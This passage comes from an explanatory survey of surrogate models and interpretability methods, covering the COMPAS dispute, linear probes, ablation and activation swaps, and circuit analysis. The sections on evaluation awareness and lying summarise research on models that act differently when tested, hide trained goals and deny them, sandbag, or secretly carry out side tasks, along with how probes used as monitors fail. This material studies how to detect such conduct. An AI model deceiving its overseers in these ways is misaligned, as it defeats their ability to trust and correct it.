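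A more direct method is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in group membership. If the decisions differ, the system discriminates, regardless of what the surrogate shows. Matching decisions are less conclusive, because the system may use a proxy for group membership, such as postcode, that the analyst left unchanged.

### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

In the best-known dispute about a surrogate, the outside analysts could not submit inputs to the system. COMPAS is a set of risk scores that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its owner, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with criminal records.

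ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted 5 or more as a higher score. In the regression, a weighted sum of the inputs gives the logarithm of the odds of a higher score. The inputs were race, sex, age band (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), the number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

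The weight for being Black rather than white was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. ProPublica reported that, after allowing for the other inputs, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, and 77% more likely to get a higher score on the separate scale for violent crime.

These percentages depend on the defendant. The 45% figure is for a man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and doesn't reoffend. Under the model, his chance of a higher score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black. If he has five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, a relative difference of only 26%.

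The weight also can't correspond to a term in COMPAS's published formula, which has no term for race. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest, and scores on three scales, which cover history of violence, education and work, and past noncompliance. ProPublica's weight might reflect questionnaire answers that it didn't have and that correlate with race, such as answers about work. Or its model might have used the wrong mathematical form for one of the inputs it did have.

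### The shape of the age effect

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that ProPublica had used the wrong mathematical form for the effect of age. To find the right one, they plotted COMPAS's raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that these scores belonged to people with no criminal history before their current arrest and the lowest possible value on every scale. Only age would then affect these scores, and they would form a straight line if the formula in Northpointe's guide were accurate.

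The edge was curved instead. The violence score fell by 0.205 a year until about age 22, by 0.070 a year until about 35, and more slowly after that. It dropped by 0.92 between 18 and 24, almost as much as the 1.09 drop between 25 and 45. ProPublica's model treats everyone under 25 as the same age.

This can produce a misleading weight for race. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within each of ProPublica's age bands, their scores would be higher because of their age, and a model without age differences inside a band would include part of that effect in its weight for race. The problem should be smaller for the general score, whose age curve is gentler, with a fall of 0.34 between ages 18 and 24.

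Rudin and her co-authors then subtracted their estimate of the age effect from the scores and tried to predict what remained, with and without race among the inputs. Adding race reduced the typical error for all four methods they used on each of the two scores, but only by about 2% to 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race, given age and criminal history.

A small improvement in prediction doesn't rule out a difference that would matter to defendants. For the general score, adding race to the linear model reduced the typical error from .573 to .562. By a rough calculation, a gap of about 0.2 points between Black and other defendants would produce that improvement. Being four years younger raises the score of someone in their twenties by about the same amount. Inputs missing from the data could still explain the gap. A surrogate can fit the scores well with a race term,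 as ProPublica's model does, or nearly as well without one, but neither kind can establish what COMPAS does with the information it has.

The reconstruction is itself inferred from outputs, and Rudin and her co-authors acknowledge that they can't verify it. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items behind the scales for education and work and for substance abuse. They also found surprisingly little dependence on criminal history, which may be partly due to an error in their inputs. They had counted charges, but Northpointe later said that COMPAS counts arrests. When the researchers switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship.

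### The replies

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the finding of racial bias and listed "misspecified regression models" among ProPublica's errors. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp, also concluded that ProPublica's statistics were faulty and did not show that COMPAS was biased.

Northpointe objected to Rudin's paper too. Its representatives wrote that the formula in the guide was a "clearly informal description" and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and her co-authors answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the description Northpointe called informal was an equation. They also took Northpointe's reply as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had conjectured. That seems fair, although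 Northpointe didn't reveal the transformation.

None of this affects ProPublica's other main finding, which compares the scores with what people went on to do and doesn't depend on any model of COMPAS:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Had a higher score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Had a low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
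| Reoffended, among those with a higher score | 63% | 59% |

Judging by the second and third rows, COMPAS's mistakes seem to fall more heavily on Black defendants, but in the fourth row a higher score means about the same thing for both groups. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't make all of these figures equal between them.

Rudin and her colleagues showed that a formula can produce this inequality without using race. Their example was a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Among people who were not arrested again, the rule wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap for COMPAS was larger, and they suggest that age and other differences between the groups may explain it.

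Even a complete description of the formula would not settle whether such a gap is acceptable, or how far the records reflect crime rather than policing, since "reoffended" here means that the police made a new arrest. A person who did not reoffend and stayed in jail because of a high score has the same complaint whichever inputs produced the score.

### Open language models as surrogates for closed ones

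Outsiders can't see the internals of many commercial language models, so researchers often study an open model, whose weights are public, and hope the findings also hold for closed ones. The open model then serves as a surrogate, although nobody has fitted it to the closed model's outputs.

Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tested how well surrogate models work in a study of eleven models. The models agreed more closely on their answers to yes-or-no questions than on the effects of removing sentences. The researchers measured each answer by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a model's probabilities for the two answers. The median squared correlation for the effects was .451 when they removed sentences and .168 when they removed single words.

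Part of the gap comes from mixing two kinds of question. If two models are usually right, both will have high log-odds when the correct answer is yes and low log-odds when it is no. Their log-odds will then correlate even if their confidence is otherwise unrelated. Chlenski and colleagues therefore separated the questions by their correct answer, and then kept only those that both models answered correctly:

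| Questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on effects of removing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All | .718 | .451 |
| Correct answer is yes | .498 | .428 |
| Correct answer is no | .407 | .429 |
| Correct answer is yes, both models right | .214 | .559 |
| Correct answer is no, both models right | .197 | .508 |

The gap nearly disappears in the second row and reverses in the last three. Keeping only correct answers also narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation, so the last two rows don't show that models agree better on reasons than on answers. But they undermine the conclusion that models agree on answers and disagree on reasons. The high figure for all questions mostly reflects agreement about which answer is right, and such agreement is a poor guide to whether two models rely on the same evidence.

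Looking inside the surrogate did not solve the problem, because finding similar attention patterns in two models does not show that they use a text in the same way. Attention governs how much information a model takes from each part of the text as it processes the rest. Chlenski and colleagues measured it in five open models and found very similar patterns, with a median agreement of .904. Yet the attention a sentence received in one model explained almost none of the variation in how much removing that sentence affected another model's answer (a median of .002).

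Chlenski and colleagues used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, as a surrogate to predict which sentence of a passage had the largest effect on GPT-4o's answer. In the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for guessing. On the other prompts, it did so only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer didn't help predict when it would identify the right sentence.

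The study left out the GPT-5 and Claude models because users can't get the necessary probabilities from them. Removing sentences shows only which parts of the text an answer depends on, not how the model processes them.

### Matching the network and predicting the outcome

A surrogate can also match a network's predictions closely without performing well at the network's task. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures how close the match is with the linearity score, the R² between a network's predictions and those of the best linear surrogate. A score of 1 means a weighted sum of the inputs reproduces the network's predictions exactly.

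In one test, a network predicted people's medical insurance costs with an R² of .87. A linear surrogate closely matched the network's predictions, with a linearity score of .92, but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only .67. A linear model fitted directly to the costs reached .78. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed included what made the network more accurate than a linear model.

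Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict California house prices in middle-income areas, then tested it on the richest and poorest tenths. The linearity score was about .65 for both the middle-income and the richest areas. In the middle-income areas, the network's typical error was .52 and the surrogate's was .72. In the richest areas, the surrogate did better, with an error of .84 compared with the network's .93. This resembles Goldberg's finding that equations could outperform the clinicians they imitated, though the cause is probably different. Goldberg's equations removed the clinicians' inconsistency, whereas a trained network already gives the same prediction every time for the same input. The surrogate may have done better here because the nonlinear patterns the network learned from middle-income areas didn't hold in the richest ones.

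These results concern predictive accuracy and don't show how either network worked. A surrogate whose only purpose is to describe a network should reproduce the network's mistakes, so poor cost predictions are not in themselves a failure. But Eshbaugh's tests do show that a fidelity of 92% gives little indication of whether the missing 8% matters.

### Using a readable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for decisions with serious consequences, institutions should use models that people can understand, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A model that people can understand needs no surrogate, so there is no separate explanation that might misdescribe its calculation.

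For COMPAS, the argument relies on evidence that simple models predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does. *Broader Issues* gives an example of a rule, found in the data by a computer, that predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin and her co-authors don't recommend using this rule, but they point out that anyone can see what it does and criticise it.

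Readable models also make mistakes easier to find and correct. The COMPAS violence score uses up to 26 questionnaire items. If each had a 1% chance of containing an error, nearly a quarter of defendants would have at least one. After Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole, he found a mistake on his COMPAS form. He couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. An approximate surrogate would not have settled this, since he needed to know what score the actual formula would have given with the correct answer. Similarly, judges can't sensibly adjust a score for something it leaves out, such as a drug treatment programme, if they don't know how much it already reflects someone's age or record.

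This argument is strong where a readable model predicts as well as an unreadable one, and weaker where the readable model would be less accurate. No small decision tree can do the work of a large language model, for example. Rudin and her co-authors also accept that removing COMPAS without a transparent replacement would leave decisions to judges, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect.

Páez defends simple surrogates on different grounds. Scientists learn from "toy models" that are literally false, such as a gas whose molecules have no size and never collide. Páez thinks a small surrogate can likewise give people a useful understanding of a complicated system without describing its algorithm, and that they should judge the surrogate by what it helps them do. Hoffman defends his equations in a similar way.

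Some of Páez's examples support Rudin's argument better than his own. In one, a checklist using only age and past failures to appear in court did as well as a random forest with 64 inputs at deciding which defendants to release before trial. But the checklist's inventors fitted it to court records, not to the forest's outputs, so it is a readable replacement for the forest, not a surrogate. Another example is a surrogate, a decision tree that imitates a random forest for predicting diabetes. People who used the tree answered questions about high-risk groups more accurately than people who used a list of rules. This shows they could read the tree, but their answers were true of the forest only where the tree matched it.

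Judging a surrogate by its purpose is reasonable, but that standard can be demanding. Páez wants surrogates to help people find changes that would improve their chances of a different decision. The sum rule for the lender with two cutoffs fails to do this despite its 92% fidelity.

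## Probes that find information the system may not use

Researchers who can see a network's activations can check what information those activations contain. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. But a probe can be extremely accurate even when the network doesn't use that property.

### How to train a probe

Fitting a linear probe is much like fitting Goldberg's equations for clinicians, but with activations instead of test scores. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones.

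1. Collect statements and label each one true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer, often at the last word. This gives a list of numbers, h, usually thousands of them.
3. Find a weight for each number so that the score w·h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones.
4. Measure how well the score classifies statements that played no part in the fitting.

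The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a given activation lies along it. A simpler method uses the difference between the average activations for each class as the direction, as Chaudhary and colleagues did in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025).

A probe's accuracy depends on the score the researcher chooses as the cutoff between the classes. Many papers therefore report the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

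A probe that does well on new examples shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. For example, suppose a network that scores loan applicants takes as input a credit rating, x, which is 1 or 3, and the applicant's sex, z, which is 1 for women and 0 for men. Two ReLU neurons compute x + z and x − z, and the output is their sum. A probe can recover z from the difference between the neurons, but their sum is 2x, so sex doesn't affect the score.

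| Applicant | First neuron | Second neuron | First minus second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, rating 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Woman, rating 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Man, rating 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Woman, rating 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A probe that subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's identifies the applicant's sex every time. Both neurons respond to sex and both affect the output, but the effects of sex cancel out, so the output is always 2x. An auditor who took the probe's accuracy as evidence of discrimination would be wrong.

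### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself and relies little on what the network encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for this by first training probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which word has which label.

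A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected that this control rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. Researchers still use the idea, often in a form that targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for instance, uses random labels to check whether a probe is detecting only an activation's position in a chain of reasoning.

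Selectivity helps separate what the probe learned from what the activations contain, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by making a property useless for the task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some of the networks, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgment. A probe could still read tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The accuracy was 82.9% for a similar network trained on mixed tenses.

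Much of this information came from the networks' initial word representations, which had been trained earlier on other text. When these representations were random instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but whether tense was useful again made little difference. In another experiment, the task depended only on the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less of this irrelevant information, so a large network's activations may contain a great deal that it never uses.

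### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses a property by deleting it from the network's activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words, and removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. If BERT then predicted words less accurately, it had presumably been using the property. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

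BERT originally predicted 94% of words correctly in this test, in which it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
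| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but removing that information did not harm the system's performance. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the removal reduced performance.

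BERT may still use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues removed information about them from the last layer, and BERT may already have used it in an earlier one. The result also depended on the task. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, removing information about where phrases end reduced its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal reduced it only to 57.3%.

The method also did a lot of unintended damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests. Deleting the detailed part of speech took 765 removals, nearly as many as the 768 numbers BERT uses to represent each word. Accuracy fell to 14.6%, but 765 random removals lowered it even further, to 4.9%, so the drop was no evidence that BERT used the property.

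Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried mean projection, which removes one direction for each part of speech, the difference between its average activations and the average for all the others. After only 45 removals, a probe could detect almost no part-of-speech information. BERT's accuracy fell to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. So BERT seems to use parts of speech, but much less than the first method suggested. A more precise method called LEACE gave similar results.

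Even a single direction from a probe can include more than the intended property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a case that should have made it as easy as possible for a probe to learn one concept, yet the probe still gave weight to other features. Removing its direction would therefore damage those features too. A removal may also have little effect even if the network normally relies on the removed information, because later parts of a network sometimes compensate for damage to earlier ones (self-repair).

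### Adding and swapping

A researcher can also push the activations along a direction, instead of removing it, and see how the output changes. For a man with a rating of 1 in the lending network, adding 1 to the first neuron's total and subtracting 1 from the second's produces exactly the activations of a woman with the same rating. The output stays at 2, so the test correctly indicates that the network doesn't use sex.

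With a push of 5, the totals become 6 and −4. The second neuron therefore passes on zero, and the output jumps to 6. The researcher might conclude that sex has a large effect on the score, but no applicant could produce those totals. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) report that such states are common in real experiments. They found that many intervention methods push networks outside their normal range of activations, and they cite experiments that multiplied a feature's strength by as much as 15.

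*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that swapping can mislead too, even though it seems safer because the new values come from a real input. In a swap, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and replaces the part of one activation that lies along the direction with the corresponding part of the other. The paper's example is a network with three hidden neurons that returns whatever number it receives. The first neuron copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second connects to the output with a weight of 2 but is always zero. The third copies the input and passes it to the output with a weight of 1, so it alone produces the output.

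For inputs of 2 and 6, the activations are (2, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 6). Suppose we replace the first input's value with the second's along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The average of those neurons is 1 for the first input and 3 for the second, so the swap adds 2 to each of them and produces (4, 2, 2). The output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6, as if the direction carried the number, but the swap produced this result by moving information from the first neuron into the second, which is normally dormant.

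Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and swapping again. Here that leaves only the second neuron, which is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears. Another check is to swap the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites Makelov and colleagues' work on a language model that had to choose between two names. Swapping one direction reduced the model's preference for the original name by 46.7%, but swapping every activation in the same layer gave −8%, a small change in the opposite direction. The direction is unlikely to be responsible for an effect that doesn't appear when the whole layer is swapped.

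Wu and colleagues disputed how often swapping activations triggers a dormant pathway in practice, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes, and they also argued that such effects can still be meaningful. Checking that the swapped activations are of a normal size doesn't rule the problem out, because a swap can trigger a dormant pathway without making any unusually large change, as *Whose Effect Is It?* points out.

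### Awareness of being tested

If a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, safety tests may not predict how it will behave in use. Several groups have therefore trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues reported an AUROC of .816 for their chosen probe. Classifiers that used only the length of the prompt or its number of special characters scored below .60, which Nguyen and colleagues took as evidence that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation.

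But tests differ from ordinary requests in more than length and punctuation. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with benchmark questions as the tests and real users' requests as the ordinary prompts. She then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in a benchmark format, such as a question with four possible answers. She also trained a second set of probes on data that included both kinds of prompt in both formats. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

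| Prompts | Usual training | Training on both formats |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary requests | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without the format, had almost no effect on it.

The second probe is better, but this experiment can't show that it detects testing. The conversational "tests" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, which don't look much like tests. The probe's training data also came from the same four sources as the prompts in the table, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use.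 This rules out format as an explanation, but some of the test prompts explicitly mention a benchmark or a test, so the probe could be responding to those words.

### Lying

Probes for lying have a further problem because researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A model lies if it states something it believes to be false, and strategic deception also requires an intention to mislead. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without intending to mislead. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be acting, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere.

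Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* (2026) that the 2025 paper's released code set the threshold differently from the method the paper described. When they corrected this, the share of deceptive responses the probe caught fell to 73.2%.

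Cooney and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, also made 13 models with secrets. Some, for example, acted on a belief that the user was female but denied having it. The models mentioned the secret in their written reasoning before denying it, which is some evidence that the denial was a lie. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of .85 on ordinary models instructed to lie, but only .52 on the models with secrets, barely better than guessing. Between the same two groups, the score of a probe trained on the model's answers to the question "did you lie?" fell from .81 to .65.

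The first probe failed partly because its threshold was in the wrong place. Its AUROC on the models with secrets was .75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), Yoo and Skapars investigated why probes fail on new kinds of lie. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other data sets. Its AUROC was .874 and .706 on two sets about insider trading, and .606 on one about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes trained directly on each new set reached between .87 and .95, so the activations contained the information, but the first probe used the wrong direction. Many directions separate the training examples about equally well, and only testing on new kinds of example can show which ones track deception and which track something that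 happened to accompany it. Correlated cues cause the same difficulty in models of clinicians.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of the things that accompany it. They collected true answers from models acting as a normal assistant and false answers from the same models acting as characters such as a flat-earther. They first tested probes on each answer with the prompt that had produced it, and then put both answers after the flat-earther's prompt, so that the prompt no longer gave the label away. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer obeyed it. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

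| Training data for the probe | Answers with their own prompts | Both answers with the character's prompt | True answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, with instructions to be honest or dishonest | .862 | .438 | .170 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | .941 | .819 | .393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | .901 | .328 | .141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | .906 | .901 | .032 |
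| Facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | .980 | .976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes did well in the first column, but in the last column they mostly ranked the false answer as more truthful. They seem to have partly learned whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes with honesty in the training data. The probe with by far the most data did worst on this test, so more examples don't help if they all share the same correlation.

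The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included prompts that told the model to answer wrongly, each followed by both a right and a wrong answer, so that following instructions no longer correlated with truth. This makes its perfect score in the last column unsurprising, and its .976 with the character's prompt is better evidence. But other correlations probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the instruction test but only .171 with the character's prompt.

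### When a correlate is good enough

Someone monitoring an AI system may not care what a probe tracks, as long as it warns them when something is wrong. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope for lie detectors, in which a detector is one tool among several and helps even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying. Under their strong hope, a detector would support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach.

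The best evidence for the weak hope comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts of 28 kinds, most of them artificial, and tested the probes on AI agents doing a task for a user. Some agents also had instructions to secretly do a second task. After each step, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no."

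The best probe reached an AUROC of .987, compared with .977 for the strongest language model that read the agents' actions, and it took far less compute to run. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for one large agent caught at least 25 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the language model. Steps that an agent took before starting its secret task counted as harmless, so a probe could not score this well just by detecting the secret instructions. The probe might be detecting disobedience rather than falsehood, but detecting either is useful for monitoring.

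False alarms are still a problem. If each innocent step has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, an honest agent that takes 100 steps has a 63% chance of setting off at least one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. For five of the eight, the AUROC was between .904 and .997, a large improvement on earlier probes. But the researchers got about the same results without a probe, by asking whether the model had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no." The median AUROC was .913 for this method and .908 for the probe.

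Goldberg's equations could also predict diagnoses without describing how clinicians reached them. Goldberg could check the equations against hundreds of diagnosed patients, but Smith and colleagues point out that nobody has a comparable set of confirmed cases of strategic deception. Developers who want to use a probe to detect strategic deception therefore have to assume that whatever the probe tracks will also be present in those cases. That assumption is easier to defend if they know what the probe tracks and whether the model uses it, so they may need some account of how the model decides even if they only want to predict what it will do.

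A probe's results can depend heavily on the conditions of the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer paying business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. With free users, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that in those conversations the model may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe is right not to flag the denials as lies, but an auditor who tested only the free version would have missed the goal.

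## Simplified circuits and replacement networks

To explain how a network gets from an input to an answer, which probes don't do, researchers build a simplified model from the network's own parts. They either remove components that seem not to matter or train a more readable substitute for some of them. They can then compare the simplified model with the network's outputs, activations and responses to interventions. These tests are stricter than any an outside surrogate has to pass, but a simplified model can pass them and still misdescribe the computation.

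### A network that compares two pairs

One Boolean task has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The answer is yes if x₁ matches x₂ and x₃ matches x₄, or if neither pair matches, and no otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, stores the results as B₁ and B₂, and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small ReLU network for this task. In the version below, ρ(x) is again the larger of x and 0, p is h₁ + h₂, and q is h₃ + h₄.

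- First layer: h₁ = ρ(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ρ(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ρ(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ρ(x₄ − x₃)
- Second layer: k₁ = ρ(p − q), k₂ = ρ(q − p), k₃ = ρ(p), k₄ = ρ(q)
- Output: y = ρ(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄), where 0 means yes and anything higher means no

So p is the gap between the first two inputs and q is the gap between the last two.

To find a circuit, a researcher removes components by setting their activations to zero and checks whether the answers change. Removing either h₁ or k₁ makes the network wrongly answer yes to 1, 0, 0, 0. But removing k₃, k₄ or both changes none of the answers to the 16 possible inputs. Four circuits made of whole neurons therefore have perfect accuracy, including the full network.

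k₃ and k₄ matter if the inputs can take values between 0 and 1, but a researcher who preferred the smallest circuit would conclude that they do nothing. For example, neither pair matches in the input 1, 0, 0.5, 0, so the answer should be yes. The full network answers yes, but without k₃ and k₄ it outputs 0.5, which means no.

Researchers use interchange interventions to test what a circuit's neurons compute. They copy some activations from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base), as in the swaps used to check probes. Then they make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the results.

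Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ together carry B₁. The base is 0, 0, 0, 0, for which the answer is yes, and the source is 1, 0, 0, 0. Copying h₁ and h₂ from the source makes p equal to 1 and leaves q at 0, so the network answers no. In the algorithm, B₁ comes from the source, where the first pair doesn't match, and B₂ comes from the base, where the second pair does, so the algorithm also answers no. The network and the algorithm agree on all 256 combinations of base and source, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

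These tests can distinguish between algorithms that give identical outputs. A rival algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then outputs yes if the two comparisons agree. It gives the same 16 answers, because both algorithms output yes exactly when an even number of inputs are 1. But the network's first-layer activations are all zero for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0, even though x₁ equals x₃ only in the first. So no neuron in that layer or any later one can encode whether x₁ equals x₃.

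Causal abstraction is the general theory behind such tests. It uses one map, τ, to translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, to translate interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i under consideration,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

In the example, τ reads B₁ as "match" when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and it ignores the second layer.

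Whether a program counts as implementing an algorithm depends on which maps between them the researcher allows. Geiger and colleagues describe a program that computes the final answer in a single step and separately records whether the first pair matches. Suppose we use that record as B₁ and define B₂ as whether the record agrees with the final answer. B₂ then always equals whether the second pair matches, so the one-step program passes as the two-step algorithm, even under interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction rules out this map by requiring a separate set of neurons for each variable, since B₂ depends on the record already used for B₁.

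### Every explanation of a tiny network

He and colleagues found that networks with the same perfect accuracy can have circuits of different sizes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations a single network can have. They trained very small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and tried to list every explanation that met the field's usual criteria.

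They searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they found every part of the network that had perfect accuracy on its own, then every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for every set of neurons that passed the interchange test perfectly. For a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found:

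| Explanation | Number that passed |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all circuits | 45,543 |
| Alignments with the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect alignments. For another XOR network, the researchers tested all 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR, and four passed.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

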